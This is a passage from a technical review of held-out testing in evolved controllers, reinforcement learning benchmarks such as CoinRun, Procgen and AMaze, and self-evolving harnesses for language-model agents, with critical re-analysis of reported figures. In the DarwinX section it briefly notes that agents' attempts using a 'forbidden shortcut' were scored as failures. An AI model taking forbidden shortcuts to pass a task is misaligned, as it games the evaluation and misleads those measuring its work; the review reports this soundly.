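| Older 38%, newer 62% | 63% | 63% |

The newer controller alone succeeds only 40% of the time in the older environment. The last mixture raises the lowest success rate to 63%, the highest possible with any mixture of these two controllers. In game theory, this mixture is the controllers' side of a Nash equilibrium, where changing only the choice of controllers or only the choice of environments brings no improvement.

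The mixture guards against forgetting. Before each trial, the algorithm picks a controller at random without looking at the environment, so it will often pick the wrong one. A program that recognised the environment and chose accordingly would score 100% and 90% in this example. The mixture's average over all the environments can't exceed that of the best single controller. Its advantages are that it does better in the worst case and doesn't depend on the newest controller being good.

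Sygkounas and colleagues compared the mixture with using only the newest controller and with choosing equally among all controllers. The table shows average success on tasks the search had not used, over two runs with 100 trials each.

| Unseen task | Newest controller | Equal mixture | COvolve's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid, six rooms | 100% | 86% | 100% |
| MiniGrid, door and key | 100% | 62% | 100% |
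| MiniGrid, locked room | 100% | 66% | 100% |
| Driving in a new town | 62% | 13% | 71% |

In all three MiniGrid tasks, the newest controller did as well as COvolve's mixture, so these results provide no evidence that the mixture improves generalisation. This is unsurprising because, in the main MiniGrid run, the newest controller also had the best average performance over the evolved environments and had forgotten little, which left the mixture little to correct. The equal mixture is a weak baseline because it often picks early controllers that never performed well.

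The mixture performed better only in the driving task. With two runs, its lead of nine percentage points is only slightly larger than the standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Success on easier tasks

Sygkounas and colleagues point out that the unseen MiniGrid tasks are much simpler than the evolved ones. The unseen tasks have at most one locked door and one key, while the evolved mazes often need several keys in the right order and have narrow passages. The researchers infer from the perfect scores that the controllers had generalised and did not over-fit to particular environments.

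This inference partly holds, because the layouts were new and a memorised route would have failed. However, the scores don't measure how far the ability extends, since a controller that reliably opens one door but often fails with three would also score 100%. When the tests are easier than the training, a controller can lose much of its ability in unfamiliar mazes and still pass, so passing is weaker evidence of generality than success on equally hard tasks would be.

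The appendix includes ObstructedMaze-Full among the unseen environments used for validation and describes it as the hardest goal-reaching benchmark, but the paper reports no score for it.

The two runs produced separate archives of evolved mazes, so the controllers from one run could also have been tested in the other run's mazes, without writing any new ones. Those mazes were equally hard because the same process produced them, and they had no influence on the controllers from the other run. Sygkounas and colleagues did not average the runs because the archives differed, but that difference would have been useful for a held-out test.

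The code of the best MiniGrid controller is better evidence of generality than the three perfect scores. The controller reads the whole grid, including every wall, key and door. It then uses A*, a standard method for finding shortest paths, to search over positions, directions, the key in hand and the state of the doors. It takes the first step of its plan and plans again. This works for any arrangement of the same kinds of object, provided the program is correct and the search finishes in time. The code for each evolved "environment" also had to generate a different layout in every trial.

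This still doesn't show that the evolving environments produced the generality. GPT-5.2 was almost certainly trained on descriptions of A*, and its instructions explained how keys and doors work. When Sygkounas and colleagues asked it to write controllers directly for the hardest evolved environments, it failed, so the intermediate environments did help it solve those. But they didn't test this direct approach on the three simple tasks, where a directly written controller might also have scored 100%.

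The driving test was harder because the new town has sharper turns, narrower lanes and more junctions than the training town. The controllers' 71% success rate there is better evidence of their limits than another perfect score would be.

### How much evolved networks forget

POET preserves an old skill by keeping a controller paired with its course, at least while the course is active, and COvolve keeps its old programs. A single evolving network has neither safeguard, and *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) measures how well such networks learn new tasks and how much they forget. The tasks changed on a fixed schedule, like the mazes of Edlund and colleagues, so the paper covers the effects of change rather than coevolution.

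Nisioti and colleagues compared two evolutionary algorithms with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and several of its variants. One of the evolutionary algorithms was an evolution strategy like POET's, and the other was a genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates its best individuals. Each run went through 20 tasks in sequence or switched ten times between two tasks. The changes between tasks included offsets to the sensor readings, different physics, and reversed actions, so that the output for "left" meant "right". The algorithms got no signal when the task changed.

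They measured learning as the score on each task at the end of training on it, and forgetting as the amount of that score lost by the end of the run. Their combined measure, learning minus forgetting, is roughly the score that remains at the end of the run. For example, a network that reaches 0.9 on a task and ends the run at 0.5 has forgotten 0.4, so its combined measure is 0.5.

On this measure, the evolution strategy was significantly better than every reinforcement-learning method in eight of 18 settings, and no reinforcement-learning method was significantly better than both evolutionary methods in any setting. The genetic algorithm learned new tasks best in ten settings, but it forgot more than the evolution strategy in all 18. The reinforcement-learning methods scored higher than the evolutionary ones on a simulated running robot, and in two tasks with reversed actions the evolution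 strategy learned only one of the two action arrangements.

Nisioti and colleagues also recorded each network's score on the next task before training on it. This is a held-out test when each task is new, but when two tasks alternate, the network has usually trained on the next one already. The evolution strategy had the highest score in 10 of 14 settings. In the hardest domain, physics puzzles in which the robot's body also changed, no method could handle an unseen level without training on it first.

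Their explanation is that an evolution strategy favors weights that still work after small random changes, because it scores altered copies at every step. If many nearby networks also solve the next task, the search can adapt without moving far from the old solution. To test this, they randomly altered copies of each final network and measured what share of the copies solved both the current task and the next. Methods with a higher share also balanced learning and forgetting better.

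With two alternating tasks, though, the next task is also the previous one. A network whose altered copies solve both has by definition not forgotten much, so part of the correlation results from the measurement itself. The runs through 20 different tasks test the explanation better.

Rewarding new behaviour, known as novelty search, made the genetic algorithm more adaptable. In a task where each switch changed which actions led to the only reward, the best individual in the population found the reward again after 57% of switches with novelty search and 11% without. Nisioti and colleagues used a different network for their main comparisons, made by averaging the weights of the whole population. It did not improve in the same way, because the average of several different solutions may solve nothing. A varied population can therefore contain a controller that works in the next environment even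 when the averaged network does not.

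## Held-out testing in reinforcement learning and in evolved agent software

Most recent work on unseen environments uses reinforcement learning rather than evolution. These experiments usually involve far more environments than evolutionary experiments, so they show more clearly how the generalisation gap depends on the number of training environments. Both fields borrow ideas from supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, such as photographs with captions.

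### What corresponds to what

A training environment serves as one training example, so evolving a controller in one maze is like training an image classifier on one photograph.

Rotating the environments resembles training a neural network on mini-batches. Each training step usually adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the error on a small random batch of examples, and the next step uses another batch. Replacing the environments every generation is like using a new batch at each step, while keeping a maze for 100 generations is like taking 100 steps on one batch. Pinville and colleagues' redrawn subset in the ball-collecting task corresponds to about 200 passes through a very small data set. A network trained that way would probably over-fit, as their controllers did.

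Training on cases from a generator that almost never repeats itself, like the one Butterworth and colleagues used, is like training on data seen only once. The learner's score on each new batch, measured before it learns from that batch, therefore already estimates how well it does on new cases from the same generator.

### Choosing winners and making long chains of decisions

That estimate is less useful in evolution, because of the way evolution uses scores. Ordinary neural-network training keeps one network and adjusts it after each batch:

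$$w\leftarrow w-\frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla L(w,x_i)$$

Here w is the vector of weights, η the step size, m the number of examples, and ∇L(w, x_i) the direction in which the error on example x_i grows fastest. An unrepresentative batch moves the weights slightly the wrong way, and later batches can move them back. Evolution compares many controllers and favours the highest scorers. This selection biases the winning score upward even when every maze is new, although the population's average score is still unbiased.

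Another difference is that each environment requires a chain of dependent decisions. An image classifier's mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next, but in a maze, each movement determines what the controller senses next, so errors accumulate. A controller that makes the right decision 99% of the time gets through 100 decisions without a mistake only 37% of the time.

The chain also makes it hard to say how much training data an environment provides. A maze of 300 steps gives a controller 300 decisions to learn from, but they all come from one layout, and many are nearly identical. Once a controller is good at its training mazes, it stops visiting their dead ends, so it gets little practice at recovering from mistakes.

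### CoinRun and the number of training levels

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) used a video game called CoinRun to measure the effect of the number of training environments. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right while avoiding obstacles that kill it on contact. A random seed determines each level, so experimenters can generate as many as they need.

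They trained some agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and others on an unlimited supply, of which each agent saw about two million. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps, and they repeated each experiment five times. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by a small image-processing network and by a deeper one.

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, unseen | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, unseen |
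|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% | 66.8% | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% | 72.5% | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% | 78.4% | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% | 87.6% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% | 98.3% |

With 100 training levels, both networks had a gap of about 33 percentage points between training and unseen levels. The deeper network's gap fell below two points at 4,000 levels, while the small network needed 16,000. From 500 levels upwards, the deeper network did better than the small one on unseen levels, even though it had more capacity to memorise the training levels.

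In a second game, the agent had to find its way through random mazes while seeing only the nine-by-nine patch of squares around it. With 1,000 training mazes, agents solved 92% of those mazes and 68% of unseen ones. The gap between the two rates was still about 12 points with 16,000 training mazes and disappeared with 128,000.

This is very different from Shorten and Nitschke's result, in which controllers evolved in only 100 mazes solved more than 97% of new ones. A simple general rule, wall-following, would work in both cases given enough time, because the algorithm that Cobbe and colleagues used also makes mazes without loops. One likely reason for the difference is the input. The maze-playing network received a picture of 64 by 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers, at every step, which gave it many ways to recognise individual mazes, while the robot in the Hard Maze had ten sensors.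 Shorten and Nitschke also tested only controllers that had solved every training maze.

Cobbe and colleagues then tried several remedies on 500 CoinRun levels. Standard supervised learning methods helped, including penalties on large weights and random changes to the images. Making the agent's actions more random during training helped more, but those agents also trained for twice as long as most of the others. Jakobi had used random variation in a simulator for much the same purpose.

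### Sixteen games and a fixed sequence of levels

The Procgen benchmark extended the experiment to 16 games. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found that they strongly overfit small sets in almost every game. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

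In many of the games, the training score also rose once the set of training levels was large enough. This rarely happens in supervised learning, where more examples are usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set contains easy levels that prepare the agent for harder ones. A large set can also help with exploration. When agents were each trained on a single difficult level, hand-picked from one of eight games, they never scored.

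In another experiment, which resembled the early runs with the artificial ant, the agents always met the same levels in the same order, moving to the next level after each success and starting again after a failure. They became competent at the first several levels in most games, which gave an "illusion of meaningful progress". When the order became random, their scores showed they had learned almost nothing about levels in general.

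Cobbe and colleagues recommended 500 training levels for regular comparisons, or 200 in an easier version of the games. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a 2020 competition whose organisers created four additional games to evaluate the entries, extending held-out testing from levels to games.

### Unseen levels in 2025 and 2026

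Researchers still use the easier protocol. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), for example, describes training on the first 200 levels of each game and testing on others drawn from an unlimited supply. Unsupervised environment design has improved some held-out scores. In *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), agents practised inside a learned model of each game. Agents whose starting situations were chosen by how informative they were scored up to 38% higher on held-out levels of a maze game, and up to 56% higher on those of a jumping game, than agents trained with practice episodes of fixed length.

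Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, argues that a gap means little without the score of an agent that acts at random on the same levels. One of the eight games Keshari studied, Heist, requires the agent to collect keys and open locks in a maze. A level pays either 0 or 10 points, so the average score converts directly into a percentage of levels solved:

| Agent in Heist | Training levels | Unseen levels |
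|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 35% | 32% |
| Trained for 8 million steps | 44% | 29% |
| Trained for 25 million steps | 69% | 30% |

In Heist, longer training raised the training score by 25 points, but the agent did no better than chance on unseen levels. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, so the extra steps may not be the only cause of the rise. The training budgets were modest, so the result doesn't mean that no agent can learn the game. Still, comparing two methods by the gap between their training and unseen scores in Heist could show a clear difference even if neither had learned anything useful for new levels. Keshari found such a difference between two networks whose unseen scores were both close to chance.

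An agent's score on held-out levels also depends on how its actions are picked. These agents assign a probability to each action, and an experimenter can either sample from those probabilities or always take the most probable action. In a digging game called Miner, the same networks scored 5.93 on unseen levels with sampling and 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. Random play scored 1.17. Keshari suggests that an agent with a fixed response may repeat a failing sequence that a random choice would eventually break. Eleven of twelve published codebases included tests on held-out levels, and nine of those eleven did not explicitly set the rule for picking actions in the test code.

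In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) tested how well robot navigation transfers between map generators. They trained a simulated wheeled robot with a laser scanner on maps from four generators. The first scatters obstacles in open space, the second builds mazes, the third makes irregular networks of passages, and the fourth assembles tiles into layouts such as warehouses and caverns. They replaced the maps every million steps during runs of 100 million steps. The table gives the success rate on 1,000 test maps from each generator, averaged over three training runs.

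| Trained on | Open space | Mazes | Passages | Tiles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open space | 99.5% | 3.3% | 49.6% | 50.5% | 50.7% |
| Mazes | 84.6% | 75.1% | 65.5% | 41.9% | 66.8% |
| Passages | 93.6% | 50.9% | 96.9% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Tiles | 98.7% | 58.9% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 86.1% |
| All four | 99.1% | 76.7% | 97.0% | 93.2% | 91.5% |

The robot trained in open space scored almost perfectly on test maps from the same generator but crashed in 97% of mazes. Replacing its maps had kept it from memorising any one of them, but every new map was still open space. Training in mazes carried over to open space much better than the reverse.

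The robot trained on all four generators did almost as well on each as that generator's specialist, although it had only about a quarter as much practice there. Its average of 91.5% isn't directly comparable with the specialists' averages, because it had trained on all four of the generators used to test it, while each specialist had trained on only one. Testing all the robots on a fifth generator, new to all of them, would have allowed a fair comparison. The closest substitute is Jestel and colleagues' trials with a real robot. It crossed a cluttered arena reliably but had failures in a maze-like layout with a dead end, which a version with memory overcame.

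In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, a reinforcement learning agent learns in a fixed environment while an outer evolutionary search adjusts its reward formula based on the agent's scores in validation environments. On four simulated robot tasks, the resulting agents did better than ordinary ones in unseen environments with different mass, friction or gravity.

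### AMaze: whole mazes and single inputs

The mazes in Godin-Dubois, Miras and Kononova (2025), in *AMaze*, are close relatives of the ten-junction maze with lamps. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one, and it can see only its current cell. Each junction on the correct route has a sign. The generator lets the experimenter control the size of the maze and the frequency of three kinds of sign:

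- A clue points the right way at a junction.
- A trap replaces a clue and points towards a dead end.
- A lure stands in a corridor and points backwards or into a wall.

In the version they tested, the agent receives eight numbers. Four describe the walls and the direction it came from, and four give the direction and kind of any sign. A clue has the value 1, a trap 0.5 and a lure 0.25, so the agent can learn to tell them apart. The agent then moves one cell north, south, east or west.

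Godin-Dubois and colleagues compared three ways of training, each using three million steps in total. In direct training, the agent practised in one difficult maze, shown in all four rotations. In gradual training, it went through ten stages, from a small maze without junctions to the same difficult maze. In interactive training, three agents practised side by side in each of ten stages, and a person designed the mazes and selected among the agents, which makes this method a small evolutionary process.

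Their first test used 18 new mazes, chosen to cover different kinds of sign and levels of complexity. They scored both arrival at the goal and a normalised reward. An agent on the shortest route, l cells long, makes l − 1 moves at a cost of 1/(l − 1) each and receives 2 for arriving:

$$\bar R=2-(l-1)\times\frac{1}{l-1}=1$$

A perfect run therefore scores 1 in a maze of any size, and detours, collisions and backward steps lower the score.

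Godin-Dubois and colleagues added a second test because a single early mistake in a maze can hide what the agent would have done correctly later. After a wrong turn, the agent has little information about how to get back, so an agent that misreads only one kind of junction may fail as often as one that has learned nothing. The eight numbers in the agent's input can take only a limited set of values, so the researchers listed every possible input, presented each one separately and checked whether the agent chose the right direction.

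They trained the agents with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, A2C and PPO. The medians in the table are over repeated training runs.

| Training | Algorithm | Mazes solved, median | Mazes solved, best run | Inputs handled correctly, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | A2C | 34.0% | 34.7% | 74.3% |
| Direct | PPO | 32.6% | 77.8% | 71.5% |
| Gradual | A2C | 25.7% | 40.3% | 72.9% |
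| Gradual | PPO | 61.8% | 70.8% | 75.5% |
| Interactive | A2C | 51.4% | 79.2% | 71.7% |
| Interactive | PPO | 66.7% | 80.6% | 74.7% |

The second test did reveal hidden competence. After direct training with A2C, the median agent failed in two-thirds of the mazes but responded correctly to about three-quarters of the inputs. Choosing randomly among the four directions would be correct for a quarter. Nearly all the agents handled corridors almost perfectly, with or without lures, so most of their mistakes were at junctions. PPO was better with clues, and A2C with traps.

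But the second test is a poor substitute for the first. Its medians all lie within four points of one another, while the share of mazes solved ranges from 26% to 67%. One reason is that it weights every input equally, however rarely that input occurs in a maze. It also includes inputs an agent may never have encountered in training.

The best runs are also less informative than they look. The success rates are all multiples of 1/72, presumably because each of the 18 mazes appeared in four rotations. If so, the best interactive agent solved 58 trials and the best directly trained agent solved 56, and both were picked by their scores on this same test. The medians are better evidence that gradual and interactive training help when the algorithm is PPO. They don't show that the order of difficulty matters, because direct training used one maze design and gradual training used ten. Training an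 agent on all ten mazes mixed together from the start would have separated the effect of variety from the effect of order.

### DarwinX: evolving the software around a language model

Since about 2025, researchers have applied evolutionary methods to the software around language models. An agent built on such a model also needs a harness, the code and instructions that specify which tools the model can use, what information it keeps and when it stops. *DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model fixed and evolves only the harness. The harness corresponds to the controller, and a task, such as a job to complete in a computer terminal, corresponds to the environment.

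A language model proposes each change after reading records of earlier attempts, so the mutations are not random. The system then compares the new harness with its parent. If Δ_t is the change in the success rate on task t, the net gain and the total loss are

$$g=\sum_t\Delta_t,\qquad R=\sum_t\max(0,-\Delta_t)$$

A change is eligible if its net gain, g, is positive and its loss, R, stays below a set limit. For example, a harness that gains 40 points on each of two tasks and loses 20 on a third has a net gain of 60 points and a loss of 20. Further runs check whether the improvement was luck. The system also keeps harnesses that do well on different tasks and tries to merge them.

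In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues evolved the harness on 94 terminal tasks, then tested it once on each of 41 others. Its score on a subset of the training tasks rose from 0.505 to 1.000, and the final harness solved 28 of the 41 held-out tasks (68.3%). Zhang and colleagues treat the 31.7-point gap between the final training score and the held-out score as over-fitting to the training signal.

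Those two percentages alone do not measure over-fitting, because the two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty. Before evolution, the harness scored 50.5% on the training subset and 61.0% (25 tasks) on the held-out set, about 10 points higher, so the held-out tasks seem to have been easier for it. Evolution added 49.5 points in training and 7.3 on the held-out tasks, so about 42 points of the improvement did not carry over to the held-out tasks.

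Even this figure combines several effects. The search changed its training subset as it ran, so the first and last scores may not cover the same tasks. The final harness was also selected from many candidates with noisy scores, so part of its training score is probably selection bias. Rerunning the first and last harnesses on all 94 training tasks would measure the training gain more cleanly.

The held-out gain is itself uncertain. The standard error of a success rate of 68.3% on 41 tasks is

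$$\sqrt{\frac{0.683\times0.317}{41}}\approx0.073$$

or about seven percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 53% to 80%. Comparing the two harnesses task by task is more sensitive, but the p-value is still 0.45. With a net gain of three tasks, that value implies that the evolved harness solved five tasks the original had failed and failed two the original had solved. If the same proportions held in a larger test, it would take about 250 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

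A repeat with another language model also showed a gain of three tasks, from 20 to 23. However, the original harness lost three attempts to infrastructure errors in that comparison, which could account for the whole difference.

Zhang and colleagues also credit the variety of harnesses that the system keeps. Four specialised harnesses solved 24, 25, 26 and 27 held-out tasks, and the merged one solved 28. These differences are much too small to support that explanation. According to an appendix, a harness built before the search on these tasks began also solved 28, so the search wasn't necessary to reach that score.

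A second experiment in the same paper gives much stronger evidence of generalisation. Zhang and colleagues evolved the harness on 300 artificial requests for web applications and tested it on 1,260 tasks from a separate benchmark. The success rate rose from 43.5% to 93.0%, counting any attempt that used a forbidden shortcut as a failure. One of the ten applications in the test, Gmail, had no counterpart in the evolution set, and the success rate on its tasks rose from 25.0% to 98.3%. The original harness came from a coding agent that was new to browsers, which left a lot of room for improvement in general browser skills.

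### Mixing five benchmarks in every batch

A harness can also over-fit to one kind of task, as Jestel and colleagues' robot did to open space. Training on several kinds of task may prevent this. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) trained a language model on 20,000 programming problems, either all of one type or divided among four types. The mixed set improved results more on mathematics problems, which were outside the training domain.

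In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) applied the same idea to harnesses. Each batch contained 12 tasks from each of five benchmarks, covering work such as programming, office documents and banking enquiries. The model attempted the 60 tasks, read the complete records and rewrote its own harness, which began as 49 lines of code. Together, the five batches used every training task once.

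Xu modelled the design on neural-network training. The source code corresponds to the weights, and each rewrite to an update. A limit on new lines, which falls from 500 to 100 over the five rounds, corresponds to a shrinking step size. The table gives average success on held-out tasks from the same five benchmarks.

| Model | Original harness | After five rounds | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
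| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 59.0% | +5.3 (1.4 to 9.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 60.6% | +5.0 (1.5 to 8.6) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 55.1% | +1.9 (−2.0 to 6.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 37.2% | −9.2 (−13.8 to −4.8) |

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol averages three separate runs, each of which gained more than 4.5 points. Xu also tested one of the evolved harnesses on five benchmarks that were not used in the evolution. The average rose by 12.5 points, but most of the gain came from a single benchmark, where the success rate rose from 34% to 90%. The original harness had often failed there because long search results exceeded the model's input limit, and the new one shortened them. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, with an interval that includes zero.

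Unlike DarwinX, this design does not select harnesses by score. Each model rewrites a single harness, and the new version replaces the old one if it passes basic checks, such as completing a trial run. Picking the best of many candidates therefore cannot inflate the result, but nothing removes a harmful change either. GPT-5.6 Luna's harness deleted old messages to save space, including requests from users. This led to long, unsuccessful attempts, which the model wrongly treated as a reason to delete even more. The share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 6% to 31%. Comparing the old and new versions on a validation set could have caught this, but would have required more runs.

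Mixing tasks did not prevent forgetting when a new kind of task was added. In two further rounds, Xu trained GPT-5.6 Sol's harness on a sixth benchmark, with 20 old tasks among the 60 in each batch. Scores on the new benchmark's image and video tasks rose by 10.4 points, but the score on one of the original benchmarks fell from 47% to 38%. A new rule had made one category of that benchmark's tasks impossible, and the old tasks in that batch happened to include none from that category.
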